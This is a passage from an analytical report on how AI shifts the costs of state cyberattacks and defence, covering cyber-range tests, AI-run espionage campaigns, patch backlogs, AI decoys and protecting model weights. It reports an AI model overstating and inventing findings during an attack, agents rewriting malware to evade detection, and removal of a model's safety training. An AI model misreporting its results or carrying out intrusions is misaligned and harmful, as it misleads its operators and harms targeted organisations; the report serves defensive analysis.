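| Infrastructure | Quicker to set up, but servers still cost money |
| Computing | A new cost, usually small |
| Risk of exposure | Mixed, because AI agents are noisy but make attribution harder |
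| Human sources, physical access, isolated networks | Little change |

If AI affects a share a of the total cost and makes that share f times cheaper, the new cost as a fraction of the old is

(1 − a) + a/f

As an invented example, suppose labour and tools make up 90% of the cost of stealing a ministry's email, and AI cuts their cost to a tenth. The theft then costs 19% of what it did before. If labour and tools make up only 40% of the cost of sabotaging a well-guarded plant, the same reduction brings the total down to 64% of what it was. Even if labour and tools were free, the saboteur would save only 40%.

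Stuxnet was probably closer to the second case, if Slayton is right that the main expense was learning how the Natanz plant worked. A model can read stolen documents far faster than an analyst, but engineers hadn't generally put the crucial details on a computer. Isolated networks also limit AI. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who points out that the leading companies' models run on specialised machines that are "functionally supercomputers". Malware inside an isolated network can't reach those machines, and someone still has to get it in.

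### What the tests measured

In 2025, AI gave people without hacking skills little help. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial for the research organisation RAND with 157 participants. All of them attempted three complete attacks on practice systems, and half could use leading chatbots. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and five for technically skilled participants, but its effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models refused to answer some questions from half of the people using them.

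In April 2026 some of the same researchers gave the challenges to AI agents, which can run programs and keep working without a person typing each request. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. One model saved time and money by building on progress that another had left on the target. Both the models and the way of using them had changed since the trial, so the comparison can't separate their effects. But a novice in 2026 gets both improvements, and together they make a very large difference.

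The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs longer tests on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed another range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

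Both of those networks were weakly defended, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes. A setup error gave the model a head start.

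The computing for all of this cost very little. These are published figures, some of them estimates.

| Job | Model | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| All of RAND's challenges | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | Under $20 |
| Fastest break-in to Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | About $50 |
| One long attempt at The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| The same | GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| The same | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |
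| Finding a five-step route to other users' data on a shared system | A frontier model | Under £150 |

The last of these comes from a separate AISI project, which cost under £1,000 in all. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route. The route depended on a mistake in how someone had set up one system, so the price is comparable to a few hours of a consultant's time rather than to the millions that brokers offer for a way into any iPhone.

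The prices for The Last Ones are per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish that range; the older Claude models did not, and GLM-5.2 completed only about 11 steps. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. On short tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On the range, the DeepSeek model did not get as far as a Claude model released seven months earlier. Attackers can therefore buy small pieces of hacking work very cheaply, but in mid-2026 they still needed a better model to run a long operation from start to finish.

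AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving. It measures the length of each short task by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The estimates rest on few models and only six tasks of eight hours or more. The newest models solved nearly all of those six, so the tests can no longer measure the upper limit of their abilities well.

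None of these tests included a security team trying to stop the attack, and AISI's ranges didn't penalise models for setting off alarms. The tests therefore leave out the work of staying hidden, which is a large part of what a state pays for. Langner attributed more than half of Stuxnet's development cost to hiding it, and a spy who sets off an alarm in the first hour loses the access they wanted. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to such tests, but warn that the results will then depend on how good the defenders are. Until someone publishes such results, the prices above are best read as the cost of getting into a network that nobody is monitoring.

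### AI-run campaigns

Real campaigns do face defenders, and the first well-documented one run largely by AI had mixed results. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model, Claude, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical stage, the model worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. The group relied overwhelmingly on free security-testing tools, so it spent little on malware.

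Only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. The hackers therefore had to check every result, which took some of the skilled labour that AI was supposed to save. Using a commercial model also let Anthropic see the activity, ban the accounts and warn the victims.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described several more campaigns, all from December 2025 to August 2026. The most relevant to cost imposition involved a Russian-speaking operator whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with Midnight Blizzard, the Russian intelligence group behind the SolarWinds hack. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. AI agents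 did much of the routine work, including registering domains and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the operator's malware, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". It is referring to static detections, which recognise a particular file or pattern. Until now, a new detection forced hackers to stop and rebuild their tools. If software does the rebuilding, a detection may take more work for the defender to create than for the attacker to evade. The case is early evidence that AI is making tools easier for attackers to replace, which moves them down the pyramid of pain.

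Another group in China, which included two undergraduates, used AI to look for flaws around the clock. One of its automated projects examined network appliances and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. By comparison, Google attributed at least ten zero-days to all Chinese state-linked groups in 2025. That figure counts only flaws used in attacks, whereas some of the group's findings may have been useless. Even so, a small team could apparently find candidates at a rate that once required a well-funded laboratory.

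Criminals and activists have also gained from AI. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen access to AI models. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including data on people's political opinions. Stolen access gives attackers free computing and helps hide them, because the AI company's records point to the legitimate customer.

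Anthropic picked these cases as the most notable, and it sees only people who use Claude. A state running an open model on its own computers would not appear in its reports. Its wider study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 is less selective. That study also covers only cases with enough detail to analyse. Many of the attackers used AI in the later, more complex stages of an operation, and Anthropic found that the usual ways of telling dangerous attackers from less dangerous ones had become less reliable.

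### How much ordinary security still stops

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a wider view than any one AI company because victims in many sectors report to it. On 24 November 2026, it described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining free automated hacking software with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people, the resulting AI agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale.

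But the NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, and it judged that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Established good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier. Kutscher had similarly concluded that most of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 came from basic failures.

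This is good evidence about most attacks and weaker evidence about the best state groups. The NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, and people notice noisy ones most often. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the intruders stayed hidden for a median of 122 days, so some of what state hackers did with AI in autumn 2026 may not be discovered until 2027.

Several security specialists also think the alarm about AI hacking has gone too far. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told Johnson that people were using recent break-ins by AI agents as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the American cyber defence agency CISA, pointed to familiar measures such as limiting what agents may do and watching for odd behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, rejected a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that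 a swarm of agents could soon take over the internet, because it left out how the swarm would survive or evade the police.

They were mostly answering claims about AI escaping human control, which is a different danger from a government using AI on purpose. Part of their argument applies to both, because an account with few permissions is less useful to any intruder, human or program, no matter who sent it. Ciaran Martin's objection doesn't apply to state attacks, because a state's agents don't need to survive on their own or hide from the state's own police.

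Other sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the capabilities of Mythos Preview, which it considered so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That might mean Mythos was less special than Anthropic suggested, but it also means that two companies had such a model. In June the intelligence agencies of several allied countries warned that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*).

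The NCSC's tone changed after the Zero Energy results. A week after its November findings, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it tells all organisations that their risk calculus has changed. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the agency urged them to revisit their risk assessments. The two statements are compatible because the November findings described what attackers had done, largely with cheap models, while the December statement described what the best models could do with their safeguards off. Good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks described in November, but nobody has yet tested it, with a security team at work, against the models described in December.

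Patching in time is getting harder, because attackers are likely to exploit flaws sooner after their disclosure. A 2025 NCSC assessment judged that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at using known flaws against systems that lack the latest fixes. The time between disclosure and use was already short, and the agency expected AI to shorten it further, according to Tech Monitor. AI makes the most difference to flaws that attackers learn about from the announcement. Mandiant's average, in which the first attack comes seven days before the fix, is a poor guide to this change because it includes zero-days that attackers found themselves.

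Suppose, hypothetically, that a company takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers need 20 days to build a working attack from its announcement. The company is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the exposure grows to 28 days, even though the company patches as fast as before. In December, the NCSC advised putting less equipment on the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

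### Who gains more

AI has helped small attackers the most relative to where they started. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that security has long depended on a shortage of skilled people. Attackers could afford tailored attacks only on a few valuable targets and used generic ones on everybody else. An AI agent can tailor attacks to thousands of minor targets at almost no extra cost, so an attacker can profit even if most of them fail.

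In the earlier example, the criminal gang's cost and expected take were both $100,000 after the hardening. If AI then halves the cost to $50,000, the gang expects a $50,000 profit and the hardened network is worth attacking again. The defender would have to cut the gang's chance of success from 5% to 2.5% to eliminate that profit.

Zhuo and colleagues deliberately leave states out of their model. States already had the skills to attack, so AI gives them scale. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, as in the Chinese campaign, a team could in principle run five to ten operations in the time it used to spend on one. The real number is probably lower, because people must check what the agents report. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to operate on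 a larger scale.

States probably gain more from AI than other attackers do when the target is difficult. AI makes hacking skill easier for everyone to acquire, so the advantage goes to whoever has more of the other things an operation needs. A state has agents abroad, analysts who know what a stolen file means, and years to wait, and it can protect its hackers from arrest. The French-speaking activist obtained a database of political opinions, while the Russian operation recovered the design of a drone's vision system, including an unannounced product, which its government could use in its war. States were also responsible for most serious attacks before these tools spread. The NCSC's chief executive said it had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind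 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

States also benefit indirectly when small attackers improve. For decades investigators took sophistication as a sign of a government's involvement, as Otto (2026) explains in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. If a student or a gang can now produce similar work, a targeted government has one less clue and more reason to hesitate before it accuses anyone. In the earlier sanctions example, the threat stopped working when the state's estimate of the chance of punishment fell from 10% to 5%. Doubts about attribution could cause a similar fall even if the sanction stayed the same.

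### What is still scarce

A state with too few skilled hacking teams to attack every target may skip a hardened network and attack an easier one. If AI lets one team run several operations at once, the state can attack both. Hardening the network then protects it only by keeping the attackers out or making the attack not worthwhile, because the state no longer has to choose between targets.

Cheaper attempts also make it worthwhile to keep trying. This table applies the two savings from the start of this section to the costs of the state with the $5 billion target in the Ebel and Mitra example. Each try again has a 5% chance of success.

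| Cost of a try | Tries worth making | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance per try below which the state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (no AI) | 18 | 60% | 2% |
| $64 million (AI affects 40% of the cost) | 27 | 75% | 1.3% |
| $19 million (AI affects 90% of the cost) | 51 | 93% | 0.4% |

In the last case, the defender has to make each try about five times less likely to succeed than before to deter the same state. The calculation again assumes that tries are independent, but dozens of failures by noisy agents would give the defender many warnings. The figures are therefore an upper limit for a defender who investigates alarms and fairly realistic for one who ignores them.

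AI may also make zero-days less scarce. An intelligence service that finds a dozen flaws a month can easily replace one that defenders discover, so it has less reason to save them for important occasions, as attackers do in Axelrod and Iliev's model. It can also use them on targets that used to be too minor.

States are still short of people who can recruit a source, tell a real discovery from a false one generated by an AI model, and decide whether a risky operation is worth the political consequences. Defenders can still make operations that depend on these people harder, for instance by keeping a plant's control systems off the internet and its engineering details off shared drives.

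AI companies control access to the best models. They can refuse requests, ban accounts and report what they see, which gives them a way to raise the cost of attacking that didn't exist five years ago. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, and Anthropic says all of them failed. The group did steal one AI vendor's keys to several companies' models, though. Open models weaken the companies' control further, since nobody can withdraw one after its release. AISI found that in mid-2026 open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, a state that can't get access to the best closed models today will be able to download something comparable within about half a year.

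## How AI changes the cost of defending

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. A software company can run a model over its own source code before it sells the product, while an outsider often has to work without the code. AI can also watch a network around the clock and run decoys that waste an intruder's time. These uses would raise C, the cost of an attack, or lower p, the attacker's chance of success. By late 2026 defenders had used AI to find many flaws but had fixed far fewer.

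### Spoiling a stockpile

A stored zero-day keeps its value only while nobody else finds the flaw. If a spy agency has 20 and each has an 80% chance of lasting another year unused, about ten will still work after three years. If defenders' AI searches cut that chance to 40%, only about one will.

The agency would then have to keep finding new flaws to maintain its stock, which takes effort even if it never attacks anyone. But AI also makes new flaws easier for the agency to find. Whether the stock shrinks therefore depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find, because the agency can still use a flaw until they fix it.

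### From a finding to an installed fix

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can search important software for flaws. Within about six weeks, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that progress, once limited by how quickly flaws could be found, was now limited by how quickly people could check, report and patch them.

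Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) has the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) has those for November.

| Open-source flaws reported by Anthropic | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
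| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and the projects patched about three. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The share patched did double, and some of the November flaws were probably only weeks old. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

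The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's ledger on the same November date. Anthropic had reported only about 13% of them to the affected projects, and says this is because people must check each one first. VulnCheck found 217 entries marked as fixed, compared with Anthropic's headline figure of 629, though either number is under 2% of the findings.

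The ledger understates defenders' progress because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, it doesn't show the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Nobody has said how many of those AI found, but a company with thousands of engineers can evidently write fixes in bulk, which a volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings can't do.

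VulnCheck also doubts the quality of the findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, while Anthropic puts its own rate of genuine findings at 94.2%. One project's rejections can't settle how accurate the findings are overall, but every wrong report takes up a maintainer's time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft checked the findings themselves and cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 private reports for six projects.

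VulnCheck's other complaint is weaker. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that the rest matter little. But a flaw that defenders fixed before anyone could use it would also have no known attacks. Across all software, researchers have disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them. A defender who knew in advance which ones could fix only those, about one-seventieth of the total, but the flaws that a careful state uses are the least likely to appear on that list.

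A fix also protects users only once it is released and installed. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that developers add to a project's main code but leave out of a released version. Attackers can read the main code too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues like these fixes into working attacks, so projects must release fixes faster. Until users install it, a published fix can make the attacker's work easier.

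Cantelli-Forti and colleagues call turning warnings into action "absorption", and expect it to stay scarce while discovery becomes plentiful. Renting more computers can expand a search for flaws, but checking a flaw takes someone who understands the program, and installing a fix takes an owner willing to interrupt a working system. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the rate m that deters an attacker includes only flaws that are found and fixed, so a growing backlog of unfixed flaws does not raise it.

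### The bill for patching fast

On 21 October 2026 the US National Security Agency urged organisations to install critical patches for PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites (NSA, 2026). Four weeks later the agency's internal classified network, NSANet, began to fail. Matishak (2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*) reports that the agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters and then closed the campus to most employees. The disruption lasted three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching PHP had caused some systems "to not come back up" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

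The agency's intelligence work reportedly continued, and officials said no cyberattack was involved. Clayton blamed the patching, not haste, and it was still unclear whether AI or a person had found the flaws. The outage is therefore good evidence that patching can disrupt even an agency full of experts, but weaker evidence about the role of AI or haste. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration also had failures that month. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the government saw no sign of a link between the latest outages.

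The argument that rushed patching is a general cause of outages comes from specialists. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told reporters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites former security officials with the same worry.

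An organisation can have good reason to install a patch without testing it first. Suppose, as an invented example, that a break-in would cost it $50 million and each day without the patch carries a 0.1% chance of one. Ten days of testing would then cost $500,000 in expected losses. Skipping the tests would raise the chance of a $5 million outage from 1% to 5%, which adds $200,000 in expected losses, so skipping is cheaper. If the daily chance of a break-in were only 0.02%, the ten days would cost $100,000 and testing would be cheaper. By making attackers faster, AI can move a defender from the second case to the first, which raises its risk of outages even if nobody attacks.

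ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) reports that when US officials debated giving federal agencies days rather than weeks to patch, many experts doubted that a shorter deadline alone would speed up patching and thought it might sometimes slow it down.

### Watching the network and running decoys

AI monitoring could shorten the time intruders spend inside a network, which matters most against spies and saboteurs who need lasting access. But responding that quickly requires letting software act without human approval. If a monitor examined a million events a day and wrongly blocked 0.01% of them, it would interrupt 100 legitimate actions daily.

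A decoy has fewer false alarms, because nobody has an honest reason to log into it. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues built one from Cowrie, a free program that imitates a computer's command line, and a language model that answers the commands Cowrie can't handle. They propose to judge decoys by a Deception Exchange Rate:

DER = (attacker effort wasted, weighted by how much each attacker matters) / (defender's total cost)

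The attacker's effort is an average of four things, each scaled against the highest value seen: time spent in the decoy, commands typed, repeat visits, and the complexity of uploaded files. The defender's cost covers equipment, storage, computing, staff time and risk. In the worked example, dividing effort (0.29) by the defender's cost (about 0.6) gives roughly 0.5. Because the scales are arbitrary, this ratio is useful only for comparing one decoy with another. It doesn't mean the decoy cost the defender two dollars for every dollar it cost the attacker.

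The team tested five open-weight models on 44 commands, and between 72% and 97% of each model's answers were plausible. A high score did not guarantee a good decoy. Gemma 4 26B-A4B fell from 97% to about 57% inside the working system, partly because it printed its own reasoning on the screen, which would reveal to any intruder that the computer was fake. Filters and stricter instructions raised its score to about 100% on a shorter set of 13 commands.

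The team also cut each session from about 13,100 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to 4,900, or roughly 63%, by letting Cowrie answer ordinary commands, reusing earlier answers and trimming the text sent to the model. The comparison is with their own first version, which relied far more on the model. Ordinary Cowrie uses no tokens at all, though intruders can spot it because it fails on common commands. The result shows that an AI decoy can be cheap to run, but the researchers did not measure the attacker's losses or test the decoy on people trying to expose it. They also had not yet connected the tested system to the design's central idea, a separate fake world that keeps a record of each intruder between visits.

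Decoys may cost attackers little money. At the prices AISI recorded, a decoy that wasted one entire long attempt by an AI agent would cost the attacker between about $1 and $85 in computing. Wasting the hackers' own attention would hurt them more. The hackers in the 2025 Chinese campaign already had to check Claude's results, and a network seeded with false passwords would give them more to check. Decoys also alert the defender to an intrusion and give a look at the intruder's tools.

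### Keeping attackers away from the best models

Besides banning accounts, AI companies can limit who gets a model. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to around 40 organisations, according to The CyberWire, and later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A state without access has to use a public commercial model or a weaker open one, so of the four outcomes, this is mostly *moved*.

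Restricting access to a model determines which governments get it first, but doesn't ensure that they use it only for defence. The National Security Agency, which both hacks foreign networks and protects American ones, was reportedly among the users of the restricted model Mythos Preview.

The value of a head start depends on what defenders do in the four to seven months before open models catch up. By November, Project Glasswing had been running for almost seven months, and 88% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had no known patch. If an open model of similar skill appeared then, attackers could use it to look for thousands of flaws that defenders knew about but had not fixed. The comparison is rough because AISI measured the four-to-seven-month gap on tests that cover much more than finding flaws. It also leaves out the partners' private fixes, which would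 make the head start look better.

The head start may also be shorter than the companies think. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic won't publish enough detail to judge. Rivals can also copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American ones (NSA, 2026). Distillation needs a large supply of answers, which account bans can make more expensive, and a model that only 200 organisations can use is harder to copy this way than one open to the public.

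### Who gains over time

Estonia has long had to plan for an attacker much larger than itself. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), officials, academics and company specialists write that an attempt that took months of expert work in 2018 takes hours of computing in 2026, while a defender's effort still grows linearly. Matching an attacker's spending is therefore hopeless. The writers want to lower the cost of defence, raise the cost of attack, and deny attackers political gains.

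The first two aims call for familiar measures, such as minimum standards for every regulated organisation. They also call for giving defenders legal authority in advance to act within hours, with a review afterwards, and for letting a regulator suspend an unsafe service. Suspension has the same kind of drawback as the NSA's patching, because it also causes an outage.

The third aim is to reduce V, the value of success. Raieste and colleagues think that campaigns against democracies mostly try to make the state look broken. They therefore want the government to choose the few functions that must not fail, rehearse a fallback for each, and tell the public quickly when something goes wrong. If citizens aren't troubled by an attack, the attacker gains little. This is a sensible response to attacks meant to be seen, such as Iran's on American water systems. It doesn't reduce the value of spying,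 because a stolen defence plan is worth just as much to the thief after the government admits losing it. The paper sets out a doctrine but doesn't test it.

A more formal account comes from two researchers at the US Federal Reserve. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat detection as an expense that recurs for ever, because monitors must keep up with attackers who keep improving. If attackers' capability grows at a yearly rate g, and the defender discounts future costs at a rate r, the total cost of keeping up is

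k / (r − g)

where k is what monitoring costs per year at the start. With their illustrative values of 0.5 for k and 10% for r, the bill is 5 if attackers never improve, 8 if they improve by 3.75% a year and 50 at 9%. At 10% or more it has no limit. Removing the dangerous capability altogether, for instance by revoking a credential or deleting a destructive tool, costs 2 in their example however fast attackers improve, because nobody can exploit something that isn't there.

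The formula holds the price of monitoring fixed, but AI is likely to lower it. If that price falls at a yearly rate d, the bill becomes k / (r + d − g). When attackers improve by 9% a year, a 5% yearly fall in the price of monitoring cuts the bill from 50 to about 8. Who gains therefore depends on the difference between the rate at which attackers improve and the rate at which monitoring gets cheaper, and nobody has good estimates of either. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by AISI, has been growing far faster than 10% a year, but a longer attack isn't necessarily harder to notice, and the agents seen so far are noisy.

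Nagaraj and Lee also argue that detection diverts attackers towards routes it doesn't cover. Suppose an attacker splits a fixed effort between a watched route and an unwatched one that are equally rewarding, with diminishing returns on each. If monitoring halves the return from the watched route, then with moderately diminishing returns the attacker raises the unwatched route's share of effort from 50% to 80%. Harm through that route rises by about a quarter, while total harm falls by about a fifth. Monitoring is still worthwhile in this example, unless the unwatched route leads to something much worse.

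Prevention does better in the model because hardening that halves the harm from a given level of attacker skill also halves the attacker's reason to invest in skill, so the harm falls to a quarter. This is deterrence by denial applied to building hacking capability. The model assumes an attacker who builds up skill for one target, whereas a state develops tools for many targets and is unlikely to cut its budget because one of them got harder. The gain from hardening also stops compounding if more capable attackers keep finding new dangerous openings, as AI searches for flaws seem to do.

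Putting a target out of attackers' reach is the only measure in the model that a better attacker can't weaken, and some defenders can do it cheaply. A water utility that takes its controllers off the internet no longer has to outpace anyone scanning for them. An aircraft maker can't do this with its designs because its engineers need them every day.

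## What it takes to protect a frontier model from a state

An AI company has a harder version of the aircraft maker's problem. Its most valuable file contains the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The computers that answer customers' questions over the internet use these weights all day.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 and the starting point for most later work, compares building a frontier model with stealing one. A developer must pay for computing, data and research, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with one copy of the weights needs only the computing to run the model, at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and its basic design, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. Stolen weights are therefore closer to a finished product than stolen plans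 for a fighter jet, which a country would still have to build.

A company can't undo the theft of a model the way it can change a stolen password, because it can't recall a file that someone else has copied. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly. The thief also escapes the account bans and monitoring that AI companies use against hackers, and can remove the model's own safeguards. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, describes taking the safety training out of Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

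The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and their size helps the defender. A 2-terabyte file would cross a connection of 10 gigabits a second in 27 minutes. If the company let only 1 megabit a second leave the computers that hold the weights, the same theft would take about six months, which would give the company time to notice it.

A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights, but it has to leave room for the model's answers. Suppose a service writes 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, and so needs 3.2 megabits a second. A thief who controlled all of that traffic could take the weights in 58 days, while one who hid them in 1% of it would need almost 16 years. In this example, the limit works well only if the company also checks that the outgoing data really consists of answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them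 extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

An output limit can't keep the research know-how behind a model from leaking. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a person can pass on some of it in a brief conversation. An output limit also doesn't stop a rival from training its own model on the model's answers.

### Grades of attacker and protection

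RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies and used their views to sort attacks into five grades of operational capacity (OC). Each grade has a matching security level (SL), the protection that would probably defeat most operations at that grade.

| Grades | The largest operation in the grade | What the security level adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited training, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, regular updates and commercial security products |
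| OC2, SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside reviews |
| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Access only through software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4, SL4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, encryption of weights in use, four layers |
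| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, strict limits on suppliers, eight layers |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher, who have far less money and hacking skill but already have access. The budgets leave out what an attacker already had. For the top two grades, that includes vast infrastructure, legal cover and the power to intercept communications, so a state's operation may be much stronger than its budget suggests.

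RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A hundred OC4 operations at full budget would cost $1 billion, as much as one OC5 operation, which helps explain why states attempt only a handful of OC5 operations. SL4 is therefore enough against most state operations, but only while no state makes the model one of its few top priorities. Ladish thinks it realistic to expect that the leading states will make it one.

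RAND's headcounts date from 2024, before AI agents could do most of the routine work in a hacking campaign. If AI makes hackers five to ten times as productive, as estimated earlier, ten professionals might do the work RAND expected of 50 to 100. That would bring some gangs close to OC4 at hacking, but it wouldn't help them much with recruiting an employee or tapping a cable.

### What each level leaves open to a state

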